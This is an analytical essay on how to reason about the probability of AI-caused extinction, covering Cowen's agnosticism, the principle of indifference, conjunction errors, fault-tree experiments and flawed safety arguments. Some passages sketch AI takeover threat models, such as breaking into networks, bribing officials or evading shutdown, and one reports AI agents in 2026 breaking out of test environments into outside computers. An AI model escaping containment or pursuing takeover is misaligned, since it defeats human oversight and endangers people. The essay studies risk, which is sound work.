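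A simpler objection is that many different scenarios could end in extinction. Suppose there are 1,000 detailed futures, each with a probability of 0.1%. Each one is very unlikely, as Cowen says. If ten of them end in extinction, the probability of extinction is 1%, and if 500 do, it is 50%. Cowen's premise is true in both cases, so it can't help anyone decide which probability is right.

The economist Bryan Caplan makes a similar claim in *AGI Doom AMA*, where he writes that his probability for "any specific extreme outcome" remains low. He argues that people can imagine an unlimited number of weird things and that the vast majority never happen. That is true, and a good reason to doubt any particular weird story. But he also says that weird things happen all the time. The probability that *some* extreme outcome occurs could be high even if each one is improbable, and the danger depends on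 how many of those outcomes would be catastrophes. Caplan concedes that rapid progress in AI has made him think doom more likely than he once did, but says his probability of "AI salvation" has risen by the same multiple.

### No proof, so no risk

Alexander's last candidate is the rule that a danger counts as zero until someone proves it is real. His example is from the start of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors found no study showing that the new virus could spread between people and told the public that there was no evidence it could. There was also no evidence that it couldn't, so the doctors had treated one possibility as the default without giving a reason.

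Some critics of AI forecasts state such a rule openly. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, the essayist deBoer says he will take extreme claims about AI seriously when people can show him the effects now, and asks them to "prove, don't predict". He is writing about AI's effects in general, and the rule is a decent protection against sales talk. It is much less suitable for extinction, because nobody would be alive to see the proof. He doesn't quite follow the rule himself, since he endorses the view that the wild predictions are very unlikely to come true, which is also a prediction, and offers Alexander a bet about the next three years.

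### Does total uncertainty mean 50%?

After rejecting these arguments for a low probability, Alexander proposes that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a probability of 50%. Anyone who gives a different number must have some information, he argues, and should say what it is.

This is a case of the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when there is no reason to choose between them. It works well for dice, because the six faces are physically alike and everyone agrees on how to count them. Nobody agrees on how to count futures:

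| How someone divides the possibilities | Number of options | Probability that humans die out |
|---|---|---|
| Humans survive, or they do not | 2 | 1/2 |
| 99 ways of surviving, or humans die out | 100 | 1/100 |
| Humans survive, or 99 ways of dying out | 100 | 99/100 |

The first row gives Alexander's 50%, and the second gives the 1% he ridiculed. He was right that the 1% depends on merely assuming that a hundred scenarios are equally likely, but his 50% depends on the same assumption about two scenarios.

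The rule still fails if it gives 50% to every uncertain statement. Humans could go extinct, survive and keep control of their future, or survive but lose control. Exactly one of these must be true, so their probabilities have to add up to 100%, but three times 50% is 150%. Giving each a third would fix the sum and put extinction at 33%. That matches Alexander's estimate only by coincidence, since he says he reached his figure by thinking about the question a lot.

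The philosopher Bas van Fraassen showed in *Laws and Symmetry* (1989) that the trouble can also arise without a long list. In his example, a factory makes cubes with sides of up to 1 metre, and we know nothing else about it. What is the probability that the next cube has a side of half a metre or less?

- If all lengths between 0 and 1 metre are equally likely, the answer is 1/2.
- The area of each face lies between 0 and 1 square metre. A side of half a metre means a face of 1/4 of a square metre, so if all areas are equally likely, the answer is 1/4.
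- The volume lies between 0 and 1 cubic metre. A side of half a metre means a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre, so if all volumes are equally likely, the answer is 1/8.

These are three answers to one question about the same cube. We have no more reason to be indifferent between lengths than between areas or volumes, so the principle contradicts itself.

The same thing happens with forecasts of AI. Suppose we know only that researchers are moving towards a rival intelligence at a steady pace and will need between 10 and 50 years from now. If all lengths of time are equally likely, the chance that they finish within 20 years is

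(20 − 10)/(50 − 10) = 25%.

But we could equally well describe their pace. They cover between 2% and 10% of the distance each year, and they will finish within 20 years if they cover at least 5%. If all speeds are equally likely, the chance is

(10 − 5)/(10 − 2) = 62.5%.

John Maynard Keynes, who gave the principle its name, knew about paradoxes like these. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), he proposed using it only for possibilities that nobody can split into smaller ones of the same kind. The principle would then apply to dice but not to the future of humanity, since anyone can divide "humans survive" further. Other philosophers would let a person with no evidence hold an imprecise credence, which is a range of probabilities instead of a single number. For someone who knew nothing, the range would run from 0 to 1, which is no more comforting than 50%.

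So ignorance alone supports neither a low probability of catastrophe nor a high one. This weakens Cowen's argument more than Alexander's. Alexander was wrong that total uncertainty means 50%, but he didn't use that rule to reach his own estimate, and he was right that anyone who gives a particular number should justify it. Cowen needs the risk to be small enough that it "should not impress you very much", and his agnosticism gives him no reason to think it is.

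### Why someone might still distrust the arguments

Cowen's defenders would have a better case if they dropped the claim that nothing can be foreseen and argued that people should heavily discount the arguments for catastrophe, because humans are bad at this kind of reasoning.

Cowen mocks the "nine-part argument" built on concepts that LessWrong users came up with eleven years earlier. If each of the nine parts has a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has about a 39% chance of being true (0.9⁹). At 80% each, the chance is about 13%. Vague concepts also make it hard to tell whether a step is sound.

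In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, Sempere (2023) cites such chains of reasoning as one reason he doubts estimates like 80% doom by 2070. He also points to selection effects in which arguments people discover and pass on. If a hundred researchers each look for a way AI might go wrong, and only those who find something write it up, readers will see many persuasive arguments and no record of the failed searches. Sempere still thinks the risk is important, but he objects to people who treat doom as almost certain.

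Experimental evidence supports Cowen's worry about talking oneself into pessimism. Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Gerald Ford or Jimmy Carter winning. People then thought the victory they had imagined was more likely. Predictions of disaster also have a poor record. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines killed far fewer. Ehrlich could describe mass hunger in a sentence, but he would have needed to know about the work of thousands of plant breeders, farmers and officials to describe how the world would avoid it.

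This is a serious case and it should lower some estimates. How far it lowers them depends on what a person would believe without the argument. Let r be the probability that the argument for catastrophe is sound, p₁ the chance of catastrophe if it is, and p₀ the chance if it isn't. Then

P = r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₀.

Suppose someone would put the risk at 90% if the argument is sound and at 0.1% if it isn't. If she gives the argument a 30% chance of being sound, she should put the risk at about 27%. If she gives it only a 5% chance, her estimate should still be about 4.6%. She would reach 0.12%, the median sceptic's figure in the eight-week project, only if she gave the argument about one chance in 4,500 of being sound. Doubts about long arguments and LessWrong jargon don't justify that much confidence that it is unsound. She would need to find actual mistakes in the argument, which would require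 engaging with it.

The value of p₀, the probability we would return to without the argument, also matters. Cowen seems to assume it is very low, which is again a choice of reference class.

The case for safety can also depend on a long chain of conditions. Developers may have to notice that a system is dangerous, understand why, correct it before anyone relies on it, and keep doing so with each new system while their competitors do the same. If five such conditions each have a 90% chance of being met once the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are met is about 59%. Selection also favors reassuring arguments as well as alarming ones, since AI companies and their investors have a great deal of money riding on the reassuring ones.

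Alexander would deny that he needs a long chain of reasoning. Steven Pinker, the psychologist, had objected that worriers treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He says his argument requires nothing more complicated about intelligence than that. This is a strong argument for expecting a rival intelligence eventually, but it doesn't show what such an intelligence would want or whether people could stop it. Most of the steps a sceptic would distrust concern those two questions. In his reply, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) notes that Alexander has given several figures for the chance of extinction, between one in five and one in three. That range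 is reasonable for a personal judgement, but nobody should treat it as a calculated result.

Finally, Cowen's remark that it is easier to destroy than to create is partly a fact about the world, and only partly one about the imagination. A watch can be broken in many more ways than it can be assembled to keep time. If disaster is easy to describe because there really are more ways for things to go badly, that ease is a reason for concern. Cowen can reply that most watches and most societies keep working because people maintain and repair what they value, but this reply holds only as long as people can still do the repairs.

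### Cowen's later forecasts and his challenge to investors

Cowen has since made his own forecasts. *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) introduces a keynote in which he expected AI to raise annual economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%, because human bottlenecks will limit its impact. He also expected it to change jobs radically without causing mass unemployment. At an event that Fortune (2026) covered in May, he made predictions about jobs while describing AI's progress as hard to comprehend, like watching the 7'4" basketball player Victor Wembanyama.

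This needn't be a contradiction, since Cowen allowed in 2023 that people can predict the short term, if imperfectly. But his forecast of 2.5% growth, if it is meant to describe AI's long-run effect on the economy, excludes both the explosive growth that some researchers expect and the collapse that others fear. To make that forecast, he had to trust an argument about bottlenecks, and he would presumably want people to judge that argument on its merits.

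Cowen has also looked for evidence in the investments of people who worry about AI. In *Mistakes in financial economics*, Cowen (2026) proposes that they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. He argues that most bad scenarios would include a period of visible trouble in which the holder could cash in before everyone died. Hardly any of these people buy the options, and he suggests that deep down they sense that AI "really won't be that bad".

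Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who expects AI to boost the economy enormously but sees a real chance that it kills everyone. If Chivers is right, a bet on falling prices would probably lose money if AI goes well and be worthless if it kills everyone. Yglesias (2026) reports in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that people worried about AI safety have given him mostly bullish investment advice, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia, and that it paid off well. This is what we should expect from people who think AI will be very powerful. Cowen has a point about scenarios with a slow build-up, where buying cheap options would make sense. But people also fail to insure against floods and house fires that they sincerely fear, so their portfolios are weak evidence of what they believe.

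If Cowen is right that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, traders can't foresee them either, so a calm market is weak evidence that AI is safe. Hindustan Times' *You can’t trade your way through the AI apocalypse* draws on the economists' distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and threats whose probabilities nobody can determine. Insurers don't know how to price the dangers of AI, and several large insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude such dangers from their policies.

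### Confidence in neither direction

Surveys of experts don't supply a reliable probability of disaster. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) describes one from 2022 in which estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.1% to 100%. In another, from December 2024, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or extreme loss of power was 10%, but a quarter of researchers put it at 1% or less and a quarter at 25% or more. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped to create modern AI, has said both that 10% is "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, agrees with the second remark.

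The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base decisions on such probabilities. They observe that governments have to set priorities and don't worry much about an alien invasion. That is sensible, but nobody has seen any sign of an alien invasion, whereas companies are openly trying to build AI systems more capable than people. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that it may be too late to act by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk.

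It would be a mistake to treat unreliable estimates as low ones. Sanjay, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that growing uncertainty should stop people from being confident of either doom or safety, but that it still warrants concern. Learning how little anyone knows should make someone who was 95% sure of extinction less worried and someone who was 99.9% sure of survival more worried.

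Probability theory can make this more exact. If a person expects to respond sensibly to new evidence, her credence today has to equal the average of the credences she might hold later, weighted by how likely she is to hold each one. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that in five years she will have good reason to put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more. Then her credence today must be at least

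0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5%.

Suppose she also sees a 10% chance that she will have good reason to put it at 5% or less. Then her credence today can be at most

0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 90.5%.

Her uncertainty about what she will learn rules out both extremes but leaves a wide range of estimates between them. The 10% figures are judgements too, and someone else could choose smaller ones. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.12% is consistent as long as he sees at most a 2.4% chance of ever having good reason to raise it to 5%. But he is then claiming to know a fair amount about what the evidence will show, which a radical agnostic says nobody knows.

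Uncertainty about AI can also shrink. Harford describes a project in which AI forecasters predict disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. They put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. Nobody can check the 2050 figure soon, but people will be able to score the forecasts of smaller disasters, and the results may be some evidence about the forecasts of large ones.

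In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) writes that he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because he doesn't know how worried he should be. He says he is far too uncertain to persuade anyone of a particular position, but with so much at stake he wants as many people as possible to think seriously about it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* compares the numbers to the product of a late-night student bull session, but also warns against laughing off the people who give them.

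*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* points out that people who dismiss the danger might be confident that there is no risk worth mentioning, or they might accept that there is one and think we should ignore it. If nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI, Cowen can't consistently be confident that the risk is negligible. His case for pressing on then has to rest on what he thinks people should do about a danger whose size they don't know.

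## Whether a danger is less likely when nobody can describe how it would happen

People who doubt that AI could wipe out humanity often ask which system would do it, with what weapon, and why nobody would stop it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, reports their complaint that the supposed dangers sound like low-quality science fiction. He worries about those dangers himself, but understands why sceptics want a detailed and plausible scenario first. Hardly anyone can give them one they accept. Some worried people describe a scenario, which critics then dispute. Others reply that a rival intelligence would think of something no human has thought of.

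### What a failure to answer shows

Concluding that AI is safe because nobody can say how it would kill us is a version of the safe uncertainty fallacy. But the lack of an answer can still be evidence of safety, and its strength depends on whether we would expect to have an answer if the danger were real.

Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 10% chance that a bridge is unsafe, and she sends engineers to examine it. If it is unsafe, they have a 90% chance of finding the fault. If it is safe, there is a 5% chance that they report a fault by mistake. They find nothing, so the chance that the bridge is unsafe falls to

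(0.10 × 0.10)/(0.10 × 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 1.2%.

Now suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and asks for the exact route. She thinks that if a catastrophe were coming, people would have only a 5% chance of describing its route convincingly in advance. If none were coming, there would be a 2% chance that somebody described a convincing route anyway. Nobody manages it, and her estimate becomes

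(0.10 × 0.95)/(0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.98) ≈ 9.7%.

The figures are invented, but the 5% is low for a good reason. An amateur can't describe how Deep Blue will beat him, but that shouldn't give him any hope of winning.

A fairer question is roughly how AI could kill everyone. If nobody could name even a broad way for software to harm billions of people, that would be a good reason to doubt the danger. Nielsen lists several, including germs far worse than COVID-19 and cyberattacks that disable power grids, banks and supply chains. People who worry about AI have more trouble explaining why an AI would do such a thing and why every attempt to stop it would fail.

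When someone can't see how a danger would happen, it also matters how much they know about the subject. Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the American military chief of staff at the end of the Second World War, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew explosives well, but he knew too little about nuclear physics to believe that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city. His disbelief was poor evidence because other people understood the mechanism and could explain it. Nobody can explain an AI catastrophe in that much detail, so his example shows only that something can be possible even if an expert can't imagine it.

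### Why details convince people

By the conjunction rule, two things can't be more probable together than either is alone:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A).

Each detail added to a scenario makes it less likely or leaves its probability unchanged. An AI attack that blacks out Europe is therefore at least as likely as one that does so in winter through French substations.

People often judge an event more likely when it is described in more detail. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed this in "Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning" (1983). They described Linda, a 31-year-old who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked 142 students which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second option can't be more probable, because every feminist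 bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% of the students chose it.

Professional forecasters made a similar mistake. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would both invade Poland and suspend relations with the United States that year. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. Adding the invasion made the story more believable because it gave a reason for the suspension.

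People judge probabilities better when they count cases. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments, 65% of students gave a higher percentage for men who were over 55 and had suffered a heart attack than for men of any age who had suffered one, even though the second group includes the first. When other students had to say how many men out of 100 fitted each description, only about 25% made this mistake. Nobody can count futures this way, so people are likely to make similar mistakes when they forecast AI.

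When a sceptic demands a detailed scenario, the added detail should lower his estimate of its probability but may well raise it. Writers who worry about AI can benefit unfairly from this. A story with dates, weapons and named companies may frighten readers more than a plain statement that AI could escape human control, although the statement is much more likely to be true.

The conjunction rule also means that refuting one detailed story may barely lower the total risk. Suppose someone puts that risk at 10%, and 0.1 percentage points of it come from one detailed scenario about a bioweapon. If a biologist proves that the weapon couldn't work, the estimate falls only to about 9.9%. An objection that applies to many scenarios would lower it far more, for example that no AI could get dangerous equipment built without people noticing.

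### The fault-tree experiment

We can also test how people treat causes that nobody mentions to them. Engineers use a diagram called a fault tree to list the ways a system can fail. The experiment in *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used one for a car that fails to start. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a paper on how people perceive risk, describes the experiment again.

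One group of students saw six main causes of failure, with more specific problems listed under each, and a seventh category called "all other problems". Two further groups saw trees with three of the six causes removed. The instructions told everyone that the named causes probably didn't cover all the possibilities. The students then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures were due to each category. Their average answers, in per cent, were:

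| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | First short tree (29) | Second short tree (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | removed |
| Starting system | 19.5 | removed | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | removed |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | removed | 34.3 |
| Other engine problems | 7.6 | 11.6 | removed |
| Mischief | 5.1 | removed | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |

In the first short tree, "all other problems" had to cover the starting system, the ignition system and mischief as well. Going by the answers of the people who saw the full tree, it should have received

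19.5 + 14.4 + 5.1 + 7.8 = 46.8%.

It received 14%. In the second short tree, it received 22.7% when it should have received 61.1%. The students gave most of the missing share to the causes the tree listed. Slovic and colleagues concluded that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind".

Car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience did only slightly better. The 16 who saw the first short tree assigned 21.5% to "all other problems", but the answers of 13 mechanics who saw the full tree implied that the figure should have been 44.1%. In another study, people who saw a short tree also thought a car was less likely to fail at all.

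The researchers compared the groups' estimates with each other and not with garage records, so they could show that the estimates were inconsistent but not which group was closer to the truth. A longer list can also mislead, since Fischhoff and colleagues found that people gave a branch of the tree more weight when it was split into two.

The participants may also have trusted the researchers not to leave out anything important. This is one of three explanations that Russo and Kolzow (1994) set out to test in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*. The others were that people can't easily think of the missing causes, and that they aren't sure what belongs under "other". Trust would be reasonable when the person who drew the tree knows all about cars. It would be much less reasonable for a list of ways AI might kill people, because nobody has seen that happen.

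Someone who reads that an AI might use a virus, nuclear weapons or an army of robots, and finds all three far-fetched, is like a student shown a short fault tree. He will probably give too little weight to the possibilities the list leaves out. The researchers could work out the correct weight from a longer tree, but nobody has a longer tree for AI.

### Chains and alternative routes

The same danger can look small or large depending on how someone lays it out. Suppose an AI takeover requires five things. The system has to seek control, people have to miss the signs, the system has to acquire resources, it has to defeat attempts to stop it, and nobody must be able to reverse the result. If each has a 40% chance, the probability of a takeover is

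0.4⁵ ≈ 1%.

Now suppose someone asks in how many ways an AI could take over, and thinks of ten. It might break into computer networks, bribe officials, make itself indispensable to an army, and so on. If each way has a 5% chance of happening and they are independent, the probability that at least one happens is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

None of the individual figures looks extreme, yet the second result is forty times the first.

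The chain makes it easy to treat each step as independent of the earlier ones. A system that had sought control and escaped notice would probably be quite capable, and so more likely than average to succeed at the later steps. If the five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened, are 40%, 60%, 80%, 90% and 90%, their product is about 16%. People who build chains also tend to forget that a step can happen in several ways. Anyone who refuses to give a step more than 90% can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

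With alternative routes, the usual mistake is to count them as independent when they all depend on the same thing. If all ten routes require an AI that wants to take over, and there is only a 10% chance that anyone builds one, then the total can't be more than 10%, however many routes people add. Each route would still have a 5% chance overall if it worked half the time for such an AI, and the total would be

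0.10 × (1 − 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 10%,

a quarter of the earlier answer. AI Impacts makes a similar point about its own list of ten arguments that AI could be an existential catastrophe, noting that they often don't point to independent scenarios or rest on independent evidence. There is also a mirror image of the problem with steps. A person who won't give any route less than 1% will arrive at 63% once somebody has listed a hundred independent ones.

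In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low* (Colbourn, 2023), a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant argued that catastrophe is unlikely because most arguments for it need quite a few hypotheses to be true. Another, David Johnston, instead listed the steps needed for a *good* outcome. He gave a 99% chance that people would put a commonsense amount of effort into keeping AI controllable, 65% that no sudden change would make that effort inadequate, and 70% that politics would then turn out all right, which gives a 45% chance that all three would happen.

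The first participant's reasoning implies that a good outcome is unlikely too. But the two outcomes can't both be unlikely if every future is one or the other, so at least one of the chains must leave something out. Johnston said his left out the possibility that control might turn out to be harder than he assumed, and that people might then put in more effort and still succeed. He also warned readers not to take his figures too seriously.

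A careful forecaster would use both layouts. She would arrange the conditions that every route shares in a chain, then ask how many ways each condition could come about.

### When the argument for safety is wrong

In some fields, experts have calculated that a disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. Then

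P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. We think there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and if it does, a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶.

That probability is one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

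A flaw rate of one in a thousand is a fairly low estimate. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many flawed papers are also never retracted.

Their main examples are particle colliders. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State started up, some people feared it might create "strange matter", a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists used an argument of about 30 steps to calculate that the risk was less than two in a billion per year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%, far larger than the risk they had calculated.

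After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, but no one would be alive to notice if they had. Their corrected estimate of the risk was under one in a trillion per year, so a flawed safety argument can still have a true conclusion.

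The formula makes extremely low estimates of risk hard to justify. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist speaking about the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva mentioned probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. Even if there were only a one in a billion chance that his argument was flawed, and a one in a billion chance of disaster if it was, the total would be about 10⁻¹⁸, which is tiny but more than 10²² times his figure.

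Nobody has published a calculation like this for AI, and the estimates are much higher, so the correction is smaller. Take the median sceptic's 0.12% from the eight-week project. If there is a 10% chance that the sceptic's reasoning is badly wrong, and the risk is 5% if so, the estimate becomes

0.90 × 0.12% + 0.10 × 5% ≈ 0.6%.

The same correction lowers very high estimates. Suppose someone would put the risk of catastrophe at 99% if her argument is right and 20% if it is wrong. If she sees a 10% chance that it is wrong, her overall estimate should be about 91%.

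The weak point of the formula is P(X|not A), the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails. It has to cover every mechanism that nobody has thought of. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what value to give it for the Large Hadron Collider. A sceptic and a worried person can therefore both use the formula correctly and reach very different estimates of the risk, because they chose different values for this term.

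Some readers worried that this reasoning would rule out every action, since no one can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks balance. That reply is sensible for pencils, but it works for AI only if building a rival intelligence is no more likely to end in disaster than not building one, and a sceptic would have to argue for that.

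### Surprises and false alarms

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo in the Marshall Islands. Ord and colleagues report that its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, a form of lithium in the bomb's fuel, and that reaction supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached parts of the islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died. The designers were leading experts who understood the relevant physics and knew that a mistake could kill people.

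Before the test, nobody could have told a sceptic exactly how the bomb would exceed its design. But everyone knew it was a bomb. Its designers had missed a way for it to be about twice as powerful as their highest estimate, which is a much smaller surprise than a machine thought to be harmless turning out to be deadly.

Scientists foresaw the danger to the ozone layer but got the details wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorine from chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. They expected a slow decline. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was falling by more than a third each spring. Reactions on the surface of ice clouds, which the earlier models had left out, were causing the loss. The United States had already banned most spray cans that used these chemicals in 1978, before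 anyone knew about the hole over Antarctica.

Fears can also grow without any evidence of harm. In the 1970s, biologists who had learned to move genes between organisms warned the public that a new organism might escape from a laboratory and cause disease. According to an account that Slovic and colleagues quote, the scariest scenarios then got the most publicity, and people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Leaders in the field soon regretted raising the subject. Laboratories worldwide have used the technique for about fifty years without causing the epidemic people feared.

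Slovic and colleagues attribute the alarm to "availability", the habit of judging an event to be likely if examples are easy to imagine. Discussing a remote danger can make it seem more likely even when the evidence points the other way. This supports Cowen's suspicion that people talk themselves into fear of AI. But the biologists also adopted safety rules early, so we can't tell how much of the good result came from the rules and how much came from the danger having been slight to begin with.

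### Unknown routes to safety

If there may be dangers nobody has thought of, there may also be protections nobody has thought of. In the discussion that Colbourn started, a participant called titotal listed eight ways in which humanity might survive the arrival of AI as generally capable as a human:

- the AI has serious flaws and makes frequent mistakes;
- conquering humanity is too difficult;
- the first such AIs are harmless and help to defeat dangerous ones;
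- specialised AI works better, so companies give up on the general kind;
- nobody can build a general AI without first learning to make it do what people want;
- making it do what people want turns out to be easy;
- an AI tries to take over too early and fails, and governments then ban the technology;
- there isn't enough computing power to run it.

He didn't claim that all of these were likely, but he was "virtually certain" that at least one of them, or one he hadn't thought of, was likely.

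The arithmetic supports him as much as it supports the pessimists. If each of his eight routes had an independent 30% chance of saving us, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%. Colbourn remarked that there are plenty of stories about doom and asked where the stories about things going right were. If people have spent more time listing disasters than escapes, the fault-tree experiment suggests that they give too little weight to the escapes they haven't listed.

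But some of titotal's routes would protect people for longer than others. If it is easy to make an AI do what people want, most of the danger from AIs with goals of their own disappears permanently. If the first general AI is too flawed to take over, somebody can build a better one a few years later. Another participant made this objection. Colbourn also doubted most of the routes, and thought warning shots would help only if they came in time.

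Unknown dangers also differ from unknown protections if an AI is hostile. A capable AI that wanted to escape control would look for routes that people had missed, as a burglar looks for the window the owner forgot, and it might find them faster than people found new protections. This helps the pessimists' case only for systems that want to escape, and it doesn't show that anyone will build one.

Matthew Barnett answered Colbourn's request with a ten-step story in which governments regulate AI in time, most systems are only slightly misaligned, and humans end up retired and prosperous while AIs run the world. This exact future is very unlikely by the conjunction rule. Concluding from this that the future will be bad would be the same mistake as inferring safety from the flaws in a story about doom.

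### Dangers that nobody can test

If people worried about AI don't have to say how it would cause harm, a critic can never show that they are wrong. Whenever the critic rules out one route, they can say the AI would use another. We learn very little from a claim that can be defended this way against every objection.

The philosopher David Thorstad makes a related complaint in a series of blog posts called "Exaggerating the Risks". He argues that when scientists can examine a proposed danger closely, the chance that it will end humanity usually turns out to be very small, and that people who believe the total risk is high then rely on dangers that are much harder to examine. The estimates in *The Precipice* (2020), by the philosopher Toby Ord, fit this pattern. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in a million from asteroids and comets, one in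 1,000 from climate change, one in ten from AI, and one in 30 from human-made dangers that nobody has foreseen.

Thorstad's objection is reasonable, since anyone who has noticed that estimates nearly always fall once scientists look closely should lower her estimates of the unexamined dangers now. But Ord may have a better reason for giving asteroids a low figure. Humans and their ancestors have survived them for millions of years, and astronomers have tracked most of the large ones. Nobody has a record like that for AI. Close study doesn't always lower estimates either, since the loss of ozone turned out to be worse than chemists had expected.

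*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a demand for objective probabilities by comparing AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. There had been no large statistical trials of the shuttle, and managers often have to rely on imprecise and disputed expert judgements because doing nothing is also a choice. But the engineers who tried to stop the launch could name the part that worried them, a rubber seal that stiffened in the cold. Their case therefore shows that people should sometimes act without a reliable probability, but not that they should act when nobody can describe how the harm would happen.

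People can test a warning that doesn't describe how a danger would come about if they use it to predict kinds of failure. Ord and colleagues suggest checking an estimate of the risk of a great disaster against the smaller, more common disasters it implies. In 2026, AI agents broke out of their test environments and into the computers of outside organisations. Researchers had warned about this kind of failure for years, but nobody had described beforehand the routes the agents took. This supports the general warnings, though it would support them more if the researchers had said in advance how often such failures would happen. The warnings would have lost credibility if capable agents had run for years without such failures.

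### Scenarios that would be dangerous to share

Nielsen gives three reasons why it is hard to make a convincing case that superintelligence could end humanity:

1. If people can describe a route in detail today, finding it didn't take superhuman intelligence.
2. If an argument is strong enough, people will act on it and prevent the disaster.
3. The most direct way to convince someone is to describe a workable route to extinction, but most people are wisely reluctant to work one out or share it.

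He calls these "persuasion paradoxes".

Describing how a danger would happen can itself be dangerous, and this is clearest in biology. Nielsen recounts that researchers accidentally made mousepox far more lethal, and that others worried a similar change would work on smallpox. A scientist who wanted to prove that an AI could help kill billions of people might have to write the instructions for doing it.

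A critic has good reason to be suspicious, though, because a crank could also claim to have a terrifying argument that he mustn't reveal. One solution is to show the argument to a few people who can judge it. The physicist Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein did something like this in 1939, when they warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in a private letter. They explained which materials might sustain a chain reaction and what the government should do, and Nielsen stresses that this was more than an intuition. Experts on weapons and computer security could review AI scenarios confidentially in the same way, then tell the public how convincing they found them without giving the details.

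Nielsen's first reason limits what even such a review could establish. The experts could confirm that a route found by humans would work, but even if they rejected every route they saw, a superintelligence might still have a better one.

### What changes people's minds

People worried about AI can also make their case without describing how the harm would happen. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from large impacts* (2021) sets out the argument that advanced AI will probably affect the world more than other developments do, so it is more likely to change humanity's long-term course, and people should try to influence it. Richard Ngo wrote in 2019 that this argument holds even if we are very uncertain about what the AI will be like.

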